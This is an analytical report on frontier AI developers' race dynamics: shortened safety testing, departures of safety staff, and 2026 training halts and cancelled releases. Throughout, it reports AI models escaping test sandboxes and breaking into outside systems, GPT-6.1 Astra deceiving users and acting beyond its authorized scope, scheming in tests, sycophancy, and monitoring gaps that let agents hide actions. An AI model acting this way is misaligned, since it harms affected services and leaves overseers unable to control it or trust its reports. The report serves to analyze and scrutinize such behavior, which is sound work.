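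Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that OpenAI executives denied GPT-5.2 was a response to Google's Gemini 3. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's applications chief, as saying that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not why it came out that week. Selected customers had already been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code red. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used such alarms before to focus everyone on one goal.

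These replies are compatible with The Verge's report, since OpenAI could have spent many months building GPT-5.2 and still launched it a week or two early. The customers' trials also provide little evidence about safety, because businesses such as the legal startup Harvey and the note-taking company Notion were mostly testing whether the model was useful. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. Rivalry probably hastened this launch, but there is no good public evidence that it shortened the safety tests.

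### The pace in 2026

Companies were still releasing models in quick succession in the summer of 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a July newsletter, covered new models from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. But OpenAI had first limited its model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Officials were now influencing the last step of the release decision, so a later launch no longer necessarily meant that a company had chosen to wait.

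In August the pace seemed to slow. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. OpenAI had just delayed its next model, Astra (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

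In September, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that industry insiders said the continuing race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Two months later, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarized an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or even whether to train them. If companies keep their best models internal, release dates will become a poor measure of how fast they are racing.

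### Telling efficiency from haste

The companies' best argument is that the number of days spent testing is the wrong measure. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it was updating its models more often and depending less on major new training runs, so it was building more automated tests that it could run on every update. Experts would continue to do deeper checks. Automated tests can run a model through thousands of questions about viruses overnight and grade the answers. If an update changes little, most earlier results should still apply.

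A simple calculation gives an idea of how much automation would have to achieve. Suppose testers need $\tau$ days on average to find a particular hidden danger, and are equally likely to find it on any day if they haven't found it yet. Their chance of finding it within $t$ days is then roughly

$$1-e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is 60 days, testers have a 95% chance of finding the danger in 180 days but only an 11% chance in a week. If automation makes them ten times faster, the chance in a week rises to 69%. They would have to work about 26 times faster to reach 95% in a week. A speedup that large is believable for questions a computer can ask and grade, but much harder to believe for a danger nobody has thought of, because no one has written a test for it.

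A developer and its customers can also differ on what counts as a small update. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, it distinguished between the testing needed for frontier models and for fine-tuned ones. A researcher at the security company SplxAI told CyberScoop that he saw less of a difference, since OpenAI kept comparing the new model to its predecessor. His team needed four to five hours to write security instructions that worked well with GPT-4.1. He expected less expert customers to reuse their old instructions, which might leave them with new vulnerabilities.

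Several kinds of evidence would help to settle whether shorter tests are more efficient or just hasty:

- OpenAI could run its current automated tests on an early version of GPT-4. If they revealed within days the dangers that experts had taken months to find, that would strongly support its claim.
- Testers could report whether a model's scores were still rising when they stopped. If another week of effort wouldn't have raised them, stopping early did no harm. METR's comment about o3 suggests that its scores would have kept rising.
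- A company could repeat the same tests on a checkpoint and on the final model, and publish both results. This matters for outside testers too, because OpenAI also gave them early checkpoints of GPT-5.
- Records of planned dates would show when testing got shorter. Better tools should save time on every launch. If the savings appear mainly in the weeks after a rival's release, haste is the likelier explanation.
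- The same records would show how often a bad result had moved a launch. If Larkfield has run tests before 20 launches, found problems before several of them and never changed a date, the tests have little influence on when it releases a model.

Most of this information is inside the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from within the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors might be able to report how the testing schedule compares with the launch schedule, if OpenAI lets them see both and publish what they find.

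### Whether holding back became rarer

In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. If the model is right, companies should have held back less as their rivals caught up. The table compares the cases on this point.

| Release | Rival event | Reported time for testing | Evidence that rivalry affected the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, held back in 2022 | None | Unknown | Anthropic's own account that it waited to avoid a race |
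| GPT-4, March 2023 | ChatGPT's rivals were preparing chatbots | Six months, including improvements | OpenAI's own account that it waited partly to avoid a race |
| Bing Chat and Bard, early 2023 | ChatGPT, and each other | Unknown | Strong, from the timing |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference the next day | One week | Circumstantial |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Unknown, but outside tests ended before R1 | Weak; a few days at most |
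| o3, April 2025 | Competition in general | Days | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3 | Unknown | Fairly strong, from a reported change of date |

Up to the end of 2025, the order of events fits the race model. The two cases of holding back came first, when few companies had comparable models, and the reports of rushed testing came later. Anthropic also became less reluctant to lead. Some early supporters had understood that the company would not release models better than its competitors' best, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals' leading models.

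Closer rivals are one possible cause, and larger potential revenue is another. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, so Anthropic could hardly have known in 2022 how much money its decision would cost. Potential revenue grew while the gap between companies shrank, and either change would make waiting harder.

The companies may also have been closer in capability in 2022 than they looked. That autumn, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and Anthropic had an early Claude, but neither was available to the public. ChatGPT's release then showed everyone that a strong competitor was ready to sell its models. This fits the finding by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that teams can become more reckless when they learn how close their rivals are, even if the gap hasn't changed.

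The evidence is also thin. There are only two early cases, and both rest mainly on the companies' own accounts. Most of the later cases involve OpenAI, whose current and former staff have talked to reporters unusually often. A company that tested its models just as briefly but whose staff talked to reporters less wouldn't appear in the table.

The slowdown of August 2026 is harder to reconcile with the race model. OpenAI held back Astra and some of its training while it still had strong competitors, so a wider lead probably doesn't explain the decision. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. The company had much stronger evidence of danger than it had for GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the government was paying closer attention.

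## Departures of safety staff

Much of what the public knows about rushed testing comes from people who quit, such as William Saunders, who left OpenAI and then described hurried safety work there. Safety researchers have seen test results and heard arguments that outsiders haven't, so what they say after resigning can be useful evidence. Their resignations also affect the company's internal reviews. If ten people review each launch and the four most worried resign, the next review will probably go more smoothly, whether or not the model is any safer.

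### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. *Someone Else Will* (2026) describes the company's promise to the team as 20% of its computing resources. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years, which would be less than 7% of the company's total if that total tripled. Even so, Fortune later reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised.

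Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, left in April 2024. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that his doubts began before November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Kokotajlo said this "sort of sealed the deal".

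Sutskever resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and Leike followed within hours. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and some of its members moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

OpenAI had promised safety research a specific amount of computing power, which its product teams also wanted. If Fortune was right that the company didn't deliver it, that is better evidence for the pessimists than anything the departing staff wrote.

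### Later exits at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. He thought his research would have more impact outside the company, where he could publish more freely. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had also left OpenAI. He described the same pressure to cut corners that appears in the race models.

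OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024. It disbanded the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". 吕 (2026) reported in the Chinese business press, in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, that Achiam no longer had the power to review new products before launch and that safety staff now worked inside the business teams. OpenAI said the team's members were still doing similar work. Safety staff inside a product team may notice problems earlier, but they may also report to a manager responsible for the launch date.

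Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly nine years. 吕 called his departure typical of the exodus of the company's safety faction, but Achiam gave no specific reason and sounded optimistic. He said that the whole world now knew about AI's potential, so he could probably pursue the same mission elsewhere. Unless he was hiding his reasons, his exit is not evidence of a protest.

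David Robinson's resignation that October is much more informative, because few people were better placed to judge how OpenAI applied its own rules. He had spent three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported that he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

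Robinson thought the problem was the company's culture more than any missing rule. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, although he said his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

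That same week, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests, so a company can hold back a release and still lose an employee who thinks it is careless.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology too fast and without sufficient safeguards.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its general pause commitment. *The Safety Exodus* quotes his letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter was cryptic and also covered bioweapons and other crises, so it is hard to use as evidence about any particular Anthropic decision.

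Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much blunter. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Because he had worked at both companies, his account is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's better safety grades reflect a different attitude to the race. But it is one person's judgment, and his posts were more about the companies' general direction than about particular decisions.

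Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed in his job. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. People with nearly the same view of the danger can make opposite decisions about their jobs, so departures are a poor measure of how many staff are worried.

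At Google DeepMind, most of the well-known exits had little to do with safety. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic two days later. In Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), current and former staff described generous offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, and complained that the laboratory had turned toward products. Stricter rules had also made some research harder to publish. This matters for safety even if nobody resigns over it, because the research included work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products.

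Nearly half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). Founders leave startups for many reasons, so without their explanations, these departures are very weak evidence about safety.

### How many left

The best-known count of safety departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is a loss of about 47%, most of it within several months. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his round numbers exclude people who worked on the safety of its existing products.

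Some turnover is normal in this industry. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cited data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. At OpenAI's rate, a group of 30 would lose about ten people within two years. The AGI safety staff apparently lost more than that in well under a year, so ordinary turnover probably explains only part of the departures.

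Hiring matters too, because a company can replace the people it loses. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It found that in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, Anthropic hired 22, and Meta hired three. DeepMind's figure fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to two in the summer of 2026. These numbers don't separate safety staff from the rest.

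OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year, according to Zeki. If it grew at that rate while the AGI safety group shrank from 30 people to 16, the group's share of that staff fell by almost three-quarters. New safety hires on other teams may have made up some of the difference, but few new employees have the standing a co-founder had to oppose a launch.

### What leavers were free to say

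In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company soon released most former employees from the terms. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

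A former OpenAI employee's silence before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that the person was content. Praise from that period is also hard to interpret. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may have meant it, but readers couldn't know what he was free to say. The terms probably also made public criticism less representative, since most of it came from people upset enough to risk a lot of money.

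Confidentiality rules still limit what staff can disclose, and companies have better reasons for these rules. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI told CBS News that three employees had broken its rules on sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that all three were on the safety team and had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization.

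Achiam, who had left by then, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret. But he argued that OpenAI had to explain what kind of information could justify a step as damaging as the dismissals. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting trade secrets or punishing a warning. Either way, the dismissals give the remaining staff a reason to be more careful about whom they talk to.

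### Reasons and destinations

The table gives the main reason each person stated in public.

| Person | Left | Role | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost trust in leadership |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of Superalignment | Products put ahead of safety; too little computing power |
| Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Co-founder | Wanted to concentrate on alignment research |
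| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser | Freedom to publish; more impact outside |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research | Pressure to set values aside |
| Achiam | OpenAI, July 2026 | Chief futurist | No specific reason |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher | Both companies racing irresponsibly |
| Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Head of transparency work | Too little care between launches |

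Loss of trust is the most common theme, and Leike is the only person in the table who complained mainly about resources. Goldman lists John Schulman among the safety staff who left in 2024, but Schulman explicitly denied leaving because OpenAI gave alignment research too little support, so it is hard to treat all of that year's departures as a protest. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

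Better offers mostly explain the departures of people outside safety, such as the seven or more researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in the summer of 2025. Money also matters to resignations because a rich employee gives up less by leaving. After Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold, but an employee's wealth has no bearing on whether their criticism is true. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon told reporters that he had quit two months before his stock options would have vested. If so, his resignation was costly, which makes his sincerity easier to believe.

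At least two of the eight people in the table, Leike and Schulman, went straight to another frontier developer, Anthropic. Nobody has published a full count for safety staff. Of all the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Departures over safety can therefore add competitors to the race, as Anthropic's founding did. In most versions of the race model, another team raises the risk.

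### How strongly departures favor either forecast

Resignation letters alone are weak evidence, because staff who are content don't publish their reasons for staying. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and one in 50 would resign publicly each year even if the companies were fairly careful, there would be six public resignations a year, at least as many as the prominent cases of 2026.

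The loss of nearly half of one group is harder to dismiss. If a pessimist had given a 50% chance that a leading developer would lose that many of its AGI safety staff within a year, and a moderate had given 20%, the departures in 2024 would favor the pessimist by 2.5 to 1. The missing computing power would add to that, but it isn't independent evidence because it was one of the reasons people left.

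Moderates would expect the companies to make concessions after such losses, and OpenAI made some. In 2024 it created a safety and security committee, added the AI security researcher Zico Kolter to its board and dropped the non-disparagement terms. But it did not rebuild the Superalignment team, and its Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. The concessions mostly concerned oversight and openness, and were a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of its computing power would have been.

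Figures on where people move give better support to Rohin Shah's argument that companies must compete on safety to attract researchers. SignalFire found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Nolan thought Anthropic had attracted some of them with its commitment to safety, its popular models and the autonomy it gives researchers. But Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in early 2026 and still attracted more departing DeepMind researchers than any other company that year. A company may be able to attract researchers by being more careful than its rivals, even if it drops the promises that are hardest to keep.

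Departures also make later evidence from inside a company harder to interpret. Kokotajlo warned that which views count as reasonable at an AI company depends on majority opinion and staff incentives, so it is unsurprising when staff conclude that their company should win the race. If the people most likely to disagree have left, agreement among those who remain is less reassuring.

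## Whether companies slowed when risks were flagged

A specific warning tests a company more directly than a resignation does, because the company must decide whether to go ahead with a planned launch or training run after someone has found a danger. The pessimists' arguments imply that developers will fix the symptom and carry on, whereas Rohin Shah expected in 2019 that they would find the cause and correct it. Six facts about each case help to test these predictions: who raised the alarm, what they found, what the company did, how long that response lasted, what the company gave up, and whether it kept training its models or using them internally.

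### Warnings in 2025

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, "felt slightly off". They had no numbers to support them, because none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. The other tests looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28, about three days after finishing the rollout, which took roughly a day to reverse. The withdrawal caused the company some embarrassment but probably cost it little money, and its other work continued.

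OpenAI launched despite the testers' warning and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches over problems such as deception, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the usual metrics looked good.

A month later, Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4 gave cause for concern. In one trial, people who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people without it on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them on May 22. The protections included filters that check questions and answers for dangerous biology. An earlier version of the filters had added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model, so the new ones may also have required considerable computing power. Anthropic is not known to have delayed the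 launch, and it continued training and using its models. It had also loosened its rule about insiders eight days before the release.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said the version had a bug, which it fixed before release. Outsiders can't tell whether the fix delayed the release.

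OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but treated it as a high-capability model as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the threshold. The agent launched with the extra protections and no known delay. OpenAI paid for monitoring, and its filters probably blocked some legitimate biology questions, but training and internal use continued.

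Both companies treated an unclear result as a danger, as a moderate would hope. But their precautions used computing power and engineers' time, and didn't require either company to let a rival launch first.

On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, a few days before it was due. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not withdraw the model once it was released. OpenAI raised the concern itself and reported no specific danger. Its researchers then trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high capability.

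OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late. The tests it ran during the delay are good evidence that safety was at least part of the reason. Chinese developers were strong in open-weight models, and one of them, Moonshot, released a powerful new one on the day of Altman's announcement, so OpenAI might also have wanted time to improve its own. Its other work continued, and it launched GPT-5 on August 7.

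### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's testers had found that the model could discover serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about 50 organizations that build or defend important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It wrote that its safety framework did not require the restriction.

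Anthropic gave up general sales of an exceptionally strong model and promised its partners up to $100 million of free use. It never set a date for a wider release, though it hoped to sell similar models once it had better safeguards. The restriction directly addressed misuse by customers, the danger that the testers had found.

It did much less to slow Anthropic down. Its staff had been using the model for weeks before the announcement and kept using it afterward, and the company went on training new models. Stix and colleagues had warned of this pattern.

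### Two halts of training at OpenAI

OpenAI has halted training for safety at least twice, both times in 2026. Neither halt is known to have covered all of the company's training. Each lasted about two weeks or less, except that one large run stayed on hold longer.

The first halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. An internal service became unstable on July 4, and OpenAI's staff began treating it as a security incident the next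 day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's testers raised another alarm, this time about Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

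The company responded in several steps:

- Right after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed.)
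- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, while smaller ones continued.
- It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By August 18 a significant number of these projects were still waiting, and safety research was first in line to resume.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The one figure it gave was that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. So if a model runs on 100 chips, monitoring it takes about 20 more, or a sixth of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) put monitoring at a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which is too high. The article also reported that OpenAI did not plan to pass the cost on to customers directly.

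The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. The company described a pause in reinforcement learning but did not mention stopping pre-training, and it kept selling its existing models. On September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold, and by September 11 it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, no more than five weeks after the first warning.

Even so, this is one of the few known cases in which a company had to act on an expensive promise and did. The promise was the rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* about safeguards during development. California's SB 53 already required the company to follow its framework, so the step wasn't wholly voluntary, but OpenAI chose to apply the rule on an uncertain result when it could have waited for firmer evidence.

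OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the reason was that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The changes OpenAI described in August were stricter, and it had already obeyed the old rule, which makes the timing look less suspicious.

### The September halt

On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

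KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an early version of a Reuters report, says that internal use of these models also stopped. It dates the incident to September 2, which would allow for a longer halt, but the more detailed account gives September 20. If September 20 is correct, the halt lasted 11 days.

During the halt, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites and programs use. OpenAI disclosed the flaw, and Brotli's developers released new versions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also moved frontier model training entirely off the internet.

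This halt was stricter than the one in the summer because it stopped internal use as well as training. OpenAI still launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while the halt was in force.

The two-and-a-half-hour delay is worrying. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September alert may have had a lower priority, but if it didn't, the company took five times as long as its own rule allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't shorten the time before someone gives the order.

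The monitoring may also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

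OpenAI says it paused internal deployment of a new model after incidents. This is a larger sacrifice than keeping a model from customers.

These responses only partly match Shah's forecast that developers would correct the cause of a failure. OpenAI investigated and extended its alignment training to more stages of development, but its main fix was better containment. In November it acknowledged that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Containment was probably the right priority, since nobody knows how to remove the cause reliably, but it does not explain why the models tried to get out.

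### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Three other developers found that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. Google and Meta confirmed incidents involving their own models.

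Disclosing an incident damages a company's reputation and helps others avoid the same mistake. But none of the three companies is publicly known to have halted training, though they may have stopped some work quietly. The cost of their repairs isn't public either. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI gave up the most after these incidents, but the attack on Hugging Face was probably also the most serious of them.

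### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during its second training halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, days or weeks before the planned October launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety concerns.

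The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two areas, one of which was honesty. It showed more deception on alignment tests and was not always truthful with users about what it had and hadn't done.

The other was "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for whether a model stays within what the user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra would go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

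Jain explained the problem as a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and avoiding laziness. If a user asks a model to update a company's website and the password doesn't work, a lazy model gives up, but one that is too determined may look for a colleague's password and use it. Developers want models to work around obstacles, but some obstacles are there to stop the model. OpenAI said in a statement that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

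Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). This suggests that a model could fail the test for release and still be good enough for staff to use. It is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the halt ended on October 1. The company kept developing the line and turned to improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

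The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. It lost a major launch and the chance to announce it at its developer conference the next day. It also had to admit, while facing strong competitors, that its newest model deceived people. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up.

Recent launches and a shortage of computing power made OpenAI's decision easier. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, pointed out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and the Sol and Luna models only the week before, so its customers already had something new. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its current model loses less by postponing the next one.

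The cancellation may have been partly for show. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and the industry was under pressure over a summer of incidents. The cancellation would still count as restraint, because no law required it.

A stronger reason for doubt is that these defects would have annoyed customers, since few businesses want a model that does things they didn't ask for and then misreports them. A company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back, so the case does less to show which forecast was right than the headlines suggested. It is still an improvement on the GPT-4o update, which launched despite testers' doubts about the model's behavior.

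Some critics welcomed the decision but were not reassured. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who wants a pause in AI development, told Al Jazeera that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. Kate Devlin of King's College London objected that technology companies, not regulators, were still deciding what was safe.

### The model OpenAI released instead

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have had it 17 to 47 days before its successor. That gap is a fair measure of the delay, since the company never released GPT-6.1 Astra but soon sold another model in the same line.

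The new model was more dangerous in some respects. According to OpenAI's launch documents, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), both models met the critical threshold for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a high rating for AI self-improvement. By OpenAI's definition, a model with this rating is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

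OpenAI's tests also found that the two models were generally harder to monitor than earlier ones. Part of the reason is commercial. A model that writes out less of its reasoning uses fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so it is cheaper to run, but a monitor has less to read. OpenAI advertised better results with fewer tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. At similar lengths, GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning was more informative than GPT-6 Astra's.

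Unlike the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, this one doesn't bother customers, who benefit from the lower price. OpenAI disclosed the problem and released the models. The release was partly justified because the models rarely evaded monitors that could see everything they did. But monitoring is one of OpenAI's main defenses, so the decision to release them is stronger evidence for the pessimists than the cancellation is for the moderates.

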